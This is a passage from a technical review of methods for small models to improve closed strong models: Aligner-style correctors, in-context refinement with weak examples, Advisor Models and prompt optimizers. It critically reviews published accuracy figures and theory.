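Ji and colleagues reply that correcting is easier to learn than answering, because the draft already contains the substance and the corrector only has to bring it into line with what people want. This argument is convincing for tone and harmful content, since a small model can notice an insult in a physics essay even if it couldn't have written the essay. The argument is much less convincing for reasoning, because finding the mistake in a proof can take as much skill as writing the proof.

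The risk also grows with the quality of the drafts. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, a the share of wrong drafts the corrector repairs, and b the share of right drafts it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = a · (1 − p) − b · p

If half the drafts are right, the corrector helps whenever a is larger than b. If 90% are right, a has to be more than nine times b. The same corrector can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one.

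*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that, on a word-sorting task, models repaired 23.5% of wrong answers and spoiled 11.1% of right ones when told where the mistake was. Only about 15% of the original answers in the study were right, so revision repaired far more answers than it spoiled. At the same rates, revision would lower the accuracy of any model that was already right more than 68% of the time.

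Ji and colleagues also measured their correctors on code (HumanEval), academic knowledge (MMLU) and competition maths (MATH). These are the gains from the seven-billion-weight corrector:

| Strong model | HumanEval | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.89% | 0.72% | 0.11% |
| Claude 2 | 1.65% | 1.25% | 0.28% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 2.68% | 0.91% | 2.36% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2.52% | 1.24% | 12.83% |

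On these three tests, neither the two-billion-weight nor the seven-billion-weight corrector lowered the score of any of the 11 models. This is decent evidence that the copying works and that the corrector doesn't ruin large numbers of answers. But the gains for GPT-4 are tiny, and the paper doesn't give scores before and after correction. Where accuracy was low, the graders sometimes compared the quality of the solution steps instead, so some of the maths gains may not come from more correct answers.

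The TruthfulQA results are slight evidence the other way. GPT-4's score fell by 0.2% to 1.2% with all three sizes of corrector, and it was the only one of the 11 models whose score fell. The largest drop is about ten questions out of 817, which could be noise, but a drop for the strongest model in the group is what we would expect if the objection were right.

Other work gives more reason to doubt that a small model can correct a stronger one. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) reports that GPT-4 repaired 37.5% of Llama 2 70B's wrong maths solutions, 26.9% of GPT-3.5's and only 8.0% of its own, partly because the problems GPT-4 gets wrong are harder. A small model correcting GPT-4 would face those same problems with less ability.

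Knowing that an answer is wrong may not be enough to correct it either. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models found out which of their answers to four-option questions were wrong and then tried again. Picking at random from the other three options would succeed 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, but the Mistral and Llama models corrected only about 17%. These models were revising their own answers, so the figures may not apply exactly to a separate corrector.

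### Correcting one sentence at a time

Some of the same researchers later accepted much of the objection. In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) write that Aligner doesn't make full use of what the strong model knows, so its results on capability tasks depend heavily on the corrector's ability. In their version, the strong model writes one sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the strong model continues from the corrected text, so it can do the rest of the reasoning itself.

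They trained maths correctors on sentences that GPT-4 and two large open models had revised, and tested them on 700 problems. An eight-billion-weight corrector raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B Instruct by 3.5 points, or about 25 problems. A 70-billion-weight corrector did little better, with gains of 3.6 to 4.1 points. In the team's own tests on the same task, the original Aligner method needed a 70-billion-weight corrector to match a two-billion-weight one that worked sentence by sentence. So rewriting whole maths answers worked well only when the corrector was about as large as the model it corrected.

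The results on ordinary questions are harder to trust. With Llama 2 70B Chat, the improvement depended strongly on how many sentences the corrector handled:

| Rounds of correction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63.2% | −29.2% |
| 3 | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| 5 | +62.7% | −13.0% |
| 7 | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| 10 | +9.9% | +22.2% |

The headline figures of 41.2% and 36.0% come from the seventh round. Whole-answer correction scored 21.3% and 7.2% in the same test, so the new method can do better. However, a user would need graded examples to decide when to stop.

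*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) leaves even more of the work to the main model. A checker interrupts the model's reasoning with corrective feedback, and the model then continues. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% in one setting and from 23.4% to 24.8% in another. The gains came from the answers the checker had flagged, while accuracy on the others hardly changed.

Both methods have to step in partway through an answer, so on many of the newest closed models only whole-answer correction is available.

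### Independent tests

*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports an IBM test of the seven-billion-weight Aligner on answers from three newer base models with seven or eight billion weights. Three reward models voted on whether each corrected answer was better than the original. Averaged over six sets of prompts, the corrected answers won 86.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement.

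Ordinary chat models did just as well as Aligner. When the team prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct to correct the same answers, the corrections won 87.4% and 87.5% of the time. IBM's two-billion-weight corrector scored 96.5%, but the comparison may not be fair because it edits only the answers it flags as harmful. Aligner's special training seems to have given it no advantage over a newer chat model with a suitable prompt. The base models had no safety training, which made their answers easy to improve, so the test provides little evidence about correcting a strong commercial model.

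Azmat and colleagues also checked which answers Aligner changed substantially. Their figures imply that it heavily rewrote 16% to 22% of the harmless answers in one test set, XSTest-Response, depending on the measure of similarity. The warm-up evidently didn't prevent unnecessary rewrites, each of which risks making an answer worse. Some of the rewrites may still be improvements, since Aligner is also meant to make answers more helpful.

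Later designs give the user more control over what the corrector changes. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a corrector that handles several objectives, including ones it was not trained on. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier placed in front of six correctors that specialize in problems such as profanity, social bias and violence. Harmless answers pass through unchanged.

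Campbell and colleagues built the classifier and correctors as small add-ons to the answering model's weights, so that the add-ons could reuse the work the model had already done to read the conversation. Outsiders can't attach them to a closed model. They could run the same add-ons on a separate open model that reads the closed model's answers, but that model would have to process each conversation from the beginning.

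## In-context refinement, which puts weak examples in the prompt

In-context refinement reverses the roles in Aligner. The small model answers first, and the strong model then writes better answers. Somerstep and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to training directly on weak labels. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

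1. A weak model answers a set of questions. Its answers are the weak labels.
2. The user puts a few of these questions in a prompt, along with the weak model's answers.
3. For each remaining question, the strong model reads the examples and writes a fresh answer.
4. The user fine-tunes the strong model on the fresh answers.

The first three steps need only black-box access. The fourth changes the strong model, so on a closed model it needs hosted fine-tuning.

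The paper's main illustration is teaching a model to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon 7B opened with a pirate greeting but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given other pirate answers from Falcon 7B in its prompt, used the same greeting and correctly named Paul Newman.

The prompt never includes the weak model's answer to the question being asked, so the strong model has no wrong answer to copy. Each prompt also contained very few weak labels, with five examples for the pirate task, three for school maths problems (GSM8K) and two for competition maths (MATH).

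The paper also describes a version called infer-and-respond. The strong model reads a batch of weak answers, sums up their style in one sentence, then answers each question using that sentence as an instruction. This transferred the style more fully than showing examples did.

### Why a few flawed examples can be enough

The theory treats the strong model as a mixture of concepts, where a concept is a way of answering, such as an assistant's ordinary voice or a pirate's. The examples tell the model which concept the user wants:

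P(y | examples, x) = Σ_k P(k | examples, x) · P(y | x, k)

Here x is the question, y the answer and k a concept. Suppose the strong model initially gives the pirate voice a probability of 1% and its ordinary voice 99%, and each weak answer is 20 times likelier to come from a pirate. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by 20:

| Weak examples in the prompt | Probability of the pirate voice |
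|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 99% |

The factual mistakes hardly matter. Both voices come from a model that has learned the actor was Paul Newman, so "John Wayne" is about equally unlikely from either and the error cancels out. Gaps in the small model's knowledge cancel out in much the same way in proxy-tuning.

Somerstep and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified regression problem. Each question is a list of d numbers, x. Each concept k has its own list of weights, β_k, and the strong model's answer under that concept is β_k · x plus random noise with variance σ². The user wants answers under one particular concept, k*. The weak model also uses k*, but it is either biased, with slightly wrong weights β_w, or has the right weights and extra noise with variance σ_w².

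When the weak model is biased, the error from training directly on its labels can't fall below the bound from the first section, a weighted sum of the squared biases of the weak model and the original strong model. If the squared biases are 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the error is at least 0.24 even with the best weighting, and collecting more weak labels doesn't lower this minimum. The bound doesn't apply to a weak model that is only noisy. Random errors average out, so direct training eventually reaches the right answer, although it needs more labels than it would if they were correct.

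For refinement, the expected error is at most a constant times:

d·σ² / n_new + Σ_{k≠k*} (α_k / α_k*) · exp(−n_ex · ρ)

The first term is the usual cost of learning from limited data, and it shrinks as the number of fresh answers, n_new, grows. The second term comes from the risk of picking the wrong concept. It depends on how much weight α the strong model gave each concept before seeing any examples, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, n_ex. The rate ρ measures how informative each example is:

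- for a biased weak model, ρ = (β_k* · β_w)² / (36σ²)
- for a noisy weak model, ρ = 1 / (16(σ² + σ_w²))

The product β_k* · β_w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the weak model's weights match the right ones. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, ρ falls to a quarter of its value, and the user needs four times as many examples to make the exponential factor equally small. So in this theory, a worse weak model increases the number of examples refinement needs but doesn't limit how accurate the strong model can become.

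### Where the assumptions may fail

The proof assumes that the strong model can already produce the wanted concept, so refinement is a way of eliciting it. If a hospital's small model has learned something from its records that the strong model has never learned, a few examples may convey the format of the answers but not the knowledge behind them.

The weak model's mistakes also must not look like evidence for another concept. In the proof, β_w overlaps only with the right concept. The paper's experiment on gender bias shows how this condition can fail. The experiment aimed to make a model write about women more often when asked about people in 52 male-dominated jobs. The training examples were short biographies of famous women with deliberate errors, such as one that described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a botanist who had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When asked to infer the values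 behind such biographies, the strong model inferred harmful ones, because the errors misrepresented the women's achievements.

Somerstep and colleagues switched to a simpler method for this task, ask-to-improve, in which the strong model sees each flawed answer and improves it. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the results:

| Training data | Accuracy of biographies (0–10) | Short stories about women |
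|---|---|---|
| None (untouched) | 8.97 | 71% |
| Flawed biographies | 7.80 | 100% |
| Improved biographies | 9.03 | 96% |

GPT-4o-mini followed the same pattern. But this method shows the strong model a wrong answer, and some errors survive. One flawed biography described the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen as a marine biologist who helped to rescue an Arctic ship. The improved version corrected her profession but kept the false claim about the rescue.

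The most questionable assumption is that the strong model uses the examples only to choose a concept and then answers as well as it can. It may instead learn to make the same mistakes. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels of examples in the prompt, for example by labelling positive film reviews "negative". Small models mostly ignored the reversal, while large ones followed it. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% when every label was wrong. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that reversed labels misled larger models more easily, in both chat models and base models.

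Wrong labels can do more harm when the prompt contains more examples. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) compared prompts whose labels were all correct with prompts whose labels were all wrong, using GPT-J, an open model. On most datasets, the gap in accuracy between the two tended to widen as the number of examples rose towards 40.

These tests are harsher than ordinary weak supervision. When every label is reversed, "give the opposite answer" is a consistent concept, and a model that infers it behaves as the theory predicts. Weak models are usually wrong only some of the time, but their errors cluster on hard questions, so a capable model might still detect a pattern and follow it.

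Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, may give some protection against wrong labels. With every label reversed, the base versions of Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31% accuracy, well below chance, while the instruction-tuned versions stayed at or above chance. The protection isn't reliable, though, since text-davinci-002 came from OpenAI's instruction-following series.

The case against direct training also depends on the theoretical setting. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh et al., 2025) studies a different one, in which training on plentiful weak labels corrects many of their errors early on but can do harm if it goes on too long. This resembles the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. The lower bound therefore explains why direct training can fail, but it doesn't show that it usually does.

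### Persona, mathematics and explanation

Somerstep and colleagues tested refinement on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, using hosted fine-tuning for the last step. The weak models were versions of Falcon, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The paper's experiments cost about $160 in total in OpenAI charges.

For the pirate task, only the weak models received an explicit instruction to talk like pirates. The training questions were the first 100 in Dolly, a public collection of requests. GPT-4o graded answers to 100 questions from each of the benchmarks AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, giving separate scores from 1 to 10 for content and pirate style. Training directly on the weak labels lowered the content score substantially, and worse labels lowered it further. Models trained on refined labels scored close to or above the original model on content and still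 learned the style.

The team chose the pirate task because style and accuracy are independent in it, which makes it easy to see what the weak model passes on and what it damages. The task demonstrates the mechanism well, but it doesn't show that refinement is useful, because a user who wanted answers in pirate style could simply ask for them. Showing that would take a task where the user can't describe the wanted behaviour in a sentence.

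In the explanation task, the weak models explained scientific topics through analogies, often badly. One Llama model compared the principle of least action to a river flowing down a mountain and said very little about the physics. Refinement again got the strong model to use the technique, here explaining by analogy, without making its explanations less accurate.

In the maths task, small models were trained on correct solutions and then produced the weak labels. GPT-4o marked an answer as right only if both the reasoning and the result matched the answer key. GPT-3.5-Turbo became more accurate than the untouched model when trained on the refined labels, but not when trained on the weak ones, so refinement met the stricter standard that the same paper argues for.

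With GPT-4o-mini, refined labels did better than weak ones, but the gains over the untouched model were small. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that stronger models may need more sophisticated refinement. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini already did these problems about as well as it could with an ordinary prompt. If so, the newest closed models will gain even less on standard maths problems.

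The maths experiments also don't test GPT-3.5-Turbo after fine-tuning on solutions it wrote without weak examples in the prompt. This control would show how much the weak model contributed, since the refined labels are the strong model's own solutions and a model can sometimes improve by training on its own output.

### Bootstrapping and a stand-in for the confidence loss

Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with two other ideas from the OpenAI study. For bootstrapping, the weak model trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. They couldn't run the confidence loss on a closed model, so they used data doubling, in which each training question appears twice, once with the weak model's answer and once with the strong model's. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores on the pirate task with labels from Llama 2 7B:

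| Method | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, style | AlpacaEval, content | AlpacaEval, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 | 8.08 | 6.71 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 | 6.14 | 8.65 |
| Data doubling | 7.92 | 2.38 | 8.58 | 2.42 |

Refinement kept most of the pirate persona and most of the answer quality. Bootstrapping produced a convincing persona but poor answers, and data doubling produced good answers with little of the persona.

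Results for the other weak models vary. On TruthfulQA, refinement and bootstrapping both averaged 7.31 for style across all four weak models, but refinement averaged 7.26 for content and bootstrapping 3.77. On AlpacaEval, refinement averaged lower for style, at 5.70 against 6.98 for bootstrapping. Refinement did worst with Falcon's labels, with style scores of 5.70 and 4.10.

The low style scores for data doubling are weak evidence about the confidence loss itself. Half of the doubled data is answers in the strong model's ordinary voice, so training on it teaches the model to drop the pirate voice half the time. The real confidence loss instead reinforces the student's current predictions, and it has no obvious equivalent for open-ended text.

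### Using the examples without fine-tuning

A user who can't fine-tune the strong model can stop after the third step and keep the weak examples in the prompt for every question. In the theory, this loses very little, because the strong model already produces the fresh answers with the examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning mainly trains it to answer that way without them.

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) independently developed a similar method and measured both versions in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, the paper that supplied the weak maths labels for the experiments above. The strong model was the base version of Llama 2 70B, and the weak model in this table is Gemma 2B. The PGRs are recomputed from the published accuracies, using a ceiling of about 72% inferred from the paper's own PGRs.

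| Method on GSM8K | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 25.2 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on all the weak labels | 29.0 | 8% |
| Four random weak examples in the prompt | 56.5 | 67% |
| Four carefully selected weak examples in the prompt | 64.1 | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on refined answers | 60.1 | 75% |

Prompting with four flawed examples worked far better than fine-tuning on thousands of them. Fine-tuning on the refined answers then added less than four points when the prompt used random examples, and less than one point when it used selected ones. Choosing better examples helped more than fine-tuning did, but Yang and colleagues point out that good ones are hard to find when nobody knows which weak answers are correct.

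They did find a useful filter for the fine-tuning data. They kept a question only if the weak model and the prompted strong model reached the same final answer. On GSM8K, about 88% of the kept answers were correct, even though Gemma solved only a quarter of the test questions. The same filter could help choose examples for a prompt. It works much less well on hard problems. On MATH, with Llama 2 7B as the weak model, only 46% of the kept answers were correct.

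The PGR of 67% probably overstates what a closed chat model would gain. Llama 2 70B is a base model, and Yang and colleagues report that it did much worse with no examples. In the proxy-tuning tests, the same model scored 9.6% on these problems without help. Any worked examples prompt a base model to reason step by step and then state an answer, which a commercial assistant does without them.

With a newer base model, Llama 3 70B, prompting alone was enough to bring out most of what the model could do on GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuning added little or did harm. Yang and colleagues therefore moved to OlympicArena, a set of very hard academic competition problems. There, Llama 3 70B with four of the weak model's solutions in the prompt scored 8.6%, below the 11.8% that the weak model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored on its own. Fine-tuning the strong model on all the weak solutions gave 12.5%,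 and the full method, which includes two stages of fine-tuning, gave 15.7%. The test had only 313 questions, so the difference between 11.8% and 8.6% is ten answers. Still, four examples weren't enough to make up for the strong model's lack of instruction tuning, which the weak model had.

*Beyond Examples* (2024) is a more relevant comparison for a closed chat model. Llama 2 7B built "thought cards", guidelines for reasoning through a problem, which were added to GPT-4o's prompt. On MATH, GPT-4o's accuracy was 79.6% with the cards and 77.2% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. A model as weak as Llama 2 7B can evidently help GPT-4o a little through the prompt alone, which is consistent with the small gains for GPT-4o-mini.

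Prompting with weak examples is easy to try because it works with any API that accepts text, even if the model doesn't return log-probabilities or continue a partial answer. The weak model runs only once, to write the examples, whereas a corrector or a scorer must run on every request. Five examples of 200 tokens each would add 1,000 input tokens to every call. Current models could read thousands of examples, and the theory predicts that more will help, but the experiments with wrong labels suggest that adding more might also do harm. Testing a few different numbers of examples on questions with known answers would help a user decide how many to include.

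### Why some error remains

The follow-up paper *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) gives a less optimistic result. It proves that both refinement and direct training on weak labels leave an irreducible error, which remains however much training data the user collects.

For direct training, the reason is the same as before. For refinement, the problem is that the strong model can misread the examples. Write q(j) for how often the user wants concept j, and C(k|j) for the probability that the strong model infers concept k from examples of concept j. The refined labels then follow concept k with probability

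q̂(k) = Σ_j q(j) · C(k|j)

Suppose the user always wants responses in a pirate's voice, and the strong model recognizes this 90% of the time. About one in ten refined labels will be in some other voice, however many the user collects. A model fine-tuned on these labels learns the same mixture of voices.

The new result is consistent with the earlier bound, in which the chance of picking the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples are added to the prompt. With any fixed number of examples, that chance is generally above zero, and relabelling more questions doesn't change it. A longer prompt can make the remaining error very small if the earlier assumptions hold. The new result matters most when those assumptions fail, for instance because the weak model's mistakes make the wanted concept look like a different one.

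An experiment on GSM8K is consistent with the proof. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better after training on refined labels than on weak ones, and best after training on answers written by GPT-4o. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3.5-Turbo may have learned things from the more capable GPT-4o that no refinement could have elicited.

The follow-up paper also describes a procedure that does converge on the right answer. It takes the concepts from the strong model and their proportions from the weak one:

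1. Collect many outputs from the strong model and use statistics to separate them into concepts.
2. Do the same with the weak model's outputs, and estimate how often each concept occurs.
3. Match each of the weak model's concepts to the most similar one from the strong model.
4. Combine the strong model's version of each concept with the weak model's proportions.

This requires more assumptions than refinement does. The outputs alone must be enough to tell the concepts apart, so no two different mixtures can produce the same text. For one standard model of language, the proof guarantees this by assuming that each hidden state can produce a word that no other state can. The weak model's version of each concept must also be clearly closer to its correct match than to any other. The guaranteed rate of improvement can be very slow. In one of the regression settings, halving the error could take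 about 256 times as much data.

Somerstep and colleagues say that the procedure is idealized and may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They tried a simple version on the persona task with GPT-4o-mini. They clustered the strong model's outputs, found the cluster most similar to the weak model's answers, and fine-tuned on it. The model learned the full persona without losing accuracy, whereas refinement preserved accuracy but transferred only part of the persona. But the test assumed that the strong model's outputs already contained both the wanted persona and an unwanted one. A commercial assistant almost never talks like a pirate unless asked to, so a user sampling its ordinary answers would find no pirate cluster.

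## Advisor Models, which train a small model to advise the closed one

A small advisor model reads each new input and writes advice for it, which goes into the strong model's prompt. In-context refinement, by contrast, can use the same weak examples for every question. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained such advisors with reinforcement learning in *How to Train Your Advisor* and called them Advisor Models. Black-box access is enough because the strong model only has to return text.

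In one test, the closed model had to review *Frankenstein* for a person called Matei, who liked ten-word reviews. Neither model was given this preference at the start, and the untrained adviser recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it recommended 8 to 10, having learned the preference only from a score for the length of each finished review.

### One training step

The team trained the adviser with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same input. One step works like this:

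1. The adviser writes a group of different pieces of advice for one input, for example eight.
2. The strong model answers the input once with each piece of advice in its prompt.
3. A program or a judge model gives each answer a reward, R.
4. GRPO adjusts the adviser's weights to make the advice that led to above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

The size of the adjustment for the i-th piece of advice depends on its advantage:

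advantage_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of the eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advice that led to the two right answers gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six pieces get −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the adviser learns nothing from that input. For a coding task, the team therefore dropped training problems that the strong model hadn't solved in any of five attempts, which left 56 out of 100.

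The gradient passes only through the advisor, so training doesn't require the strong model's weights or log-probabilities. But the reward is a noisy measure of the advice's quality, because the strong model may fail by chance after good advice or succeed despite bad advice. Averaging several answers to each piece of advice would reduce the noise, but the team could not afford the extra calls.

Even without averaging, training on 200 examples with 20 passes through the data and groups of eight takes 200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 calls to the strong model. Asawa and colleagues estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained their advisers with cheaper closed models such as GPT-4o mini, then used the same advisers with frontier models. This is possible because the advice is ordinary text, which any language model can read.

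### Advice before or after a first attempt

In the two-step version, the adviser writes advice based only on the input, and the strong model then answers with that advice in its prompt. In the three-step version, the strong model writes a draft, the adviser comments on it, and the strong model revises it. This resembles Aligner, except that the strong model writes the final answer and can ignore a bad suggestion.

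In the three-step version, the strong model drafts an answer, the small model comments on the draft, and the strong model revises it. Commenting on a draft is easier than advising without one, and this version learned better on tax calculations. It needs two calls to the strong model for each user question, though during training the drafts can all be generated once in advance.

For a coding agent, which works through a long series of actions, the adviser gave new advice every five steps. The team also tried letting the strong model decide when to ask for advice, but frontier models rarely asked. In Weak-for-Strong Harnessing, the small model writes the whole workflow instead of only giving advice.

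### Results with the models used in training

Asawa and colleagues chose three tasks that they expected to be rare in the closed models' training data:

- The tax task gives the model a person's details and the filing instructions, and asks what they owe or are due back. It used the easiest level of a benchmark called RuleArena, with 75 training cases and 25 test cases.
- The translation task is from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English. The prompt includes translations of similar phrases. The score, chrF, measures how closely the characters match a reference translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.
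- The coding task is to fix problems in a Python library in as few steps as possible without fixing fewer of them.

| Measure | Strong model | Untouched | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Coding problems fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
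| Steps per coding problem | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

Untrained advisers noticeably hurt performance on two of the three tasks, so it's a bad idea to use a small model's advice without checking that it helps. Training the advisers removed the harm and, on tax and translation, produced large gains over the closed model without advice.

In one of these experiments, a three-billion-weight Qwen model advised a seven-billion-weight one on Kalamang translation. To measure a ceiling, the team also trained the larger model directly with reinforcement learning. The larger model scored 31.17 on its own, 38.98 with advice and 42.38 after direct training, so advice achieved 70% of the gain from direct training. Both methods were still improving when training stopped. PGR can't be calculated without the adviser's own translation score, which isn't available.

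That missing score also matters for interpreting the result, because the method allows an adviser to write a complete translation and present it as advice. If the adviser became a decent translator during training, the strong model might have copied some of its work.

### Transfer to stronger models

The table shows what happened when the trained advisers worked with stronger or newer models that had played no part in their training:

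| Measure | Strong model | Untouched | With adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations correct | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Steps per coding problem | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Steps per coding problem | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

The tax result is impressive, but it comes from only 25 test cases. Each case counts for four percentage points, so these percentages must be averages over repeated runs. The gain amounts to between four and five more correct calculations out of 25.

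An earlier version of the paper used GPT-5 for this test, and the model's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 53.6%. The conference listing's abstract for *How to Train Your Advisor* still describes this as a 71% improvement, which is relative to a very low starting score. GPT-5 did much worse than the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, and the team had no clear explanation.

According to the abstract, the adviser also reduced Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 24.6%, but the drop from 31.7 to 26.3 steps is 17%. The 24.6% matches the drop from 19.1 to 14.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the adviser trained with.

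On Kalamang translation, the adviser added 12.7 points to GPT-4o mini but only 1.6 to GPT-5. Asawa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge the adviser supplied. GPT-5 alone scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini with its adviser, so switching to GPT-5 would have worked just as well as training an adviser. Whether switching would be cheaper depends on how many translations the user needs.

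After 20 passes through the training data, a seven-billion-weight adviser did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance on 100 competition maths problems. This is what we would expect if the adviser mostly provides missing information or procedures. It also means that Advisor Models aren't purely a method of elicitation, since some of what the adviser passes on may be new to the strong model.

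An adviser seems to do little harm outside the task it was trained on. GPT-4o mini solved about as many maths problems with advisers trained on review length or teaching style as it did alone.

### Compared with one fixed prompt

A cheaper alternative is to find one good prompt and use it for every input. The main baseline for this is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed to improve prompts by having a language model read about its failures. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and repeats these steps:

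1. Pick a prompt from those that score best on at least one validation example. A prompt that is best on six examples is twice as likely to be picked as one that is best on three.
2. Run it on a few training examples and collect the full record of each attempt, including details such as error messages or the requirements it missed.
3. Show these records to a language model and ask it to rewrite the prompt.
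4. Keep the new prompt as a candidate if it does better on the same few examples, and score it on the validation examples.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. Keeping prompts that are best on only a few examples stops the search from settling too early on one approach.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6% across six tasks while using up to 35 times fewer attempts. In their experiments, however, GRPO trained the model that did the tasks, and there was no adviser.

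Asawa and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they gave GEPA and trained advisers the same number of reward calculations. GEPA scored 58.4% on tax and 33.0 on Kalamang, while the advisers scored 76.8% and 45.8. On tax, GEPA was also 6.4 points below the 64.8% that GPT-4.1 mini scored alone. It is odd for an optimizer to do worse than no optimization, and a user could have gone back to the original prompt, so this loss is better evidence about this run than about fixed prompts in general.

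The preference tasks are stronger evidence for advice that varies with the input. On three of them, advisers earned at least 94% of the maximum reward with GPT-4o mini, while GEPA barely improved on the unoptimized prompts. In a larger test with 100 people, each with a preferred review length, GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 alone. Listing everyone's true preference in the prompt raised this only to 0.63, while a trained adviser raised it to 0.85. A model has trouble using a single prompt when most of it is irrelevant to the current request. But if the preferences are known, an ordinary program could add the right one to each prompt, which would probably make the adviser unnecessary.

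Sayana and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can also help when the result is one fixed prompt. Their trained model, which they call a prompting policy, can in principle write different prompts for different tasks. In the experiments, they used it to find one good prompt for each task. The prompt writer was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the strong model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | Prompting policy |
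|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 57.1% | 63.9% | 65.4% |
| Finding the first mistake in a bracket-matching exercise | 63.3% | 79.2% | 91.3% |
| Working out who is lying | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90.1% |
| Retail customer service with tools | 73.9% | 82.6% | 91.3% |
| Airline customer service with tools | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% |

The winning prompts contained concrete procedures. On the bracket task, for example, the prompt told the model to recompute the state of the brackets itself instead of relying on the working it was checking.

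The test sets were small. The retail scores are consistent with 17, 19 and 21 successes out of 23 tasks, which would mean the policy beat GEPA by two tasks. On the pronoun task, the difference from GEPA wasn't statistically significant. The results for brackets and lying are more convincing.

To speed up training, the prompt writer could also receive earlier prompts with their scores and written criticism of the resulting errors. This raised final accuracy by less than three points but cut training on the bracket task from 195 steps to 102. The best bracket prompt added 28 points to Flash, the model it was trained with, but only 7.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 to Flash-Lite.

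### ExecTune and advice the strong model can follow

Correct advice may still be too vague for the strong model to use. *ExecTune* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) trains the small model, called a guide, to write strategies that a particular closed model can carry out. The paper defines a strategy's executability as the probability that the closed model carries it out successfully.

Their training has two stages. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a problem with its correct solution and writes a strategy. If the closed model fails to solve the problem with that strategy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revises the strategy and the closed model tries again. The guide then learns by supervised fine-tuning to write the strategies that worked.

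The second stage uses GRPO with a more elaborate reward. If the guide's output isn't in the required format, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is:

reward = R + β + γ · J − κ · max(0, R_alone − R)

R is the reward for the closed model's answer with the strategy, and R_alone is its reward without one. β is a small constant bonus for correct formatting. J is a judge model's score for the quality of the strategy, and it is zero if the strategy reveals the answer. The last term subtracts an extra κ from the guide's reward when the closed model was right alone but wrong with the strategy, to reduce the damage that untrained advisers can do.

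The guide was Qwen3 1.7B. The closed model was Claude 3.5 Haiku for school maths (GSM8K) and the older Claude 3 Haiku for the two coding tests:

| Method | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide alone | 73.4 | 47.5 | 71.4 |
| Closed model alone | 70.9 | 68.7 | 73.2 |
| Three similar solved examples in the prompt | 76.0 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| Untrained guide | 73.5 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
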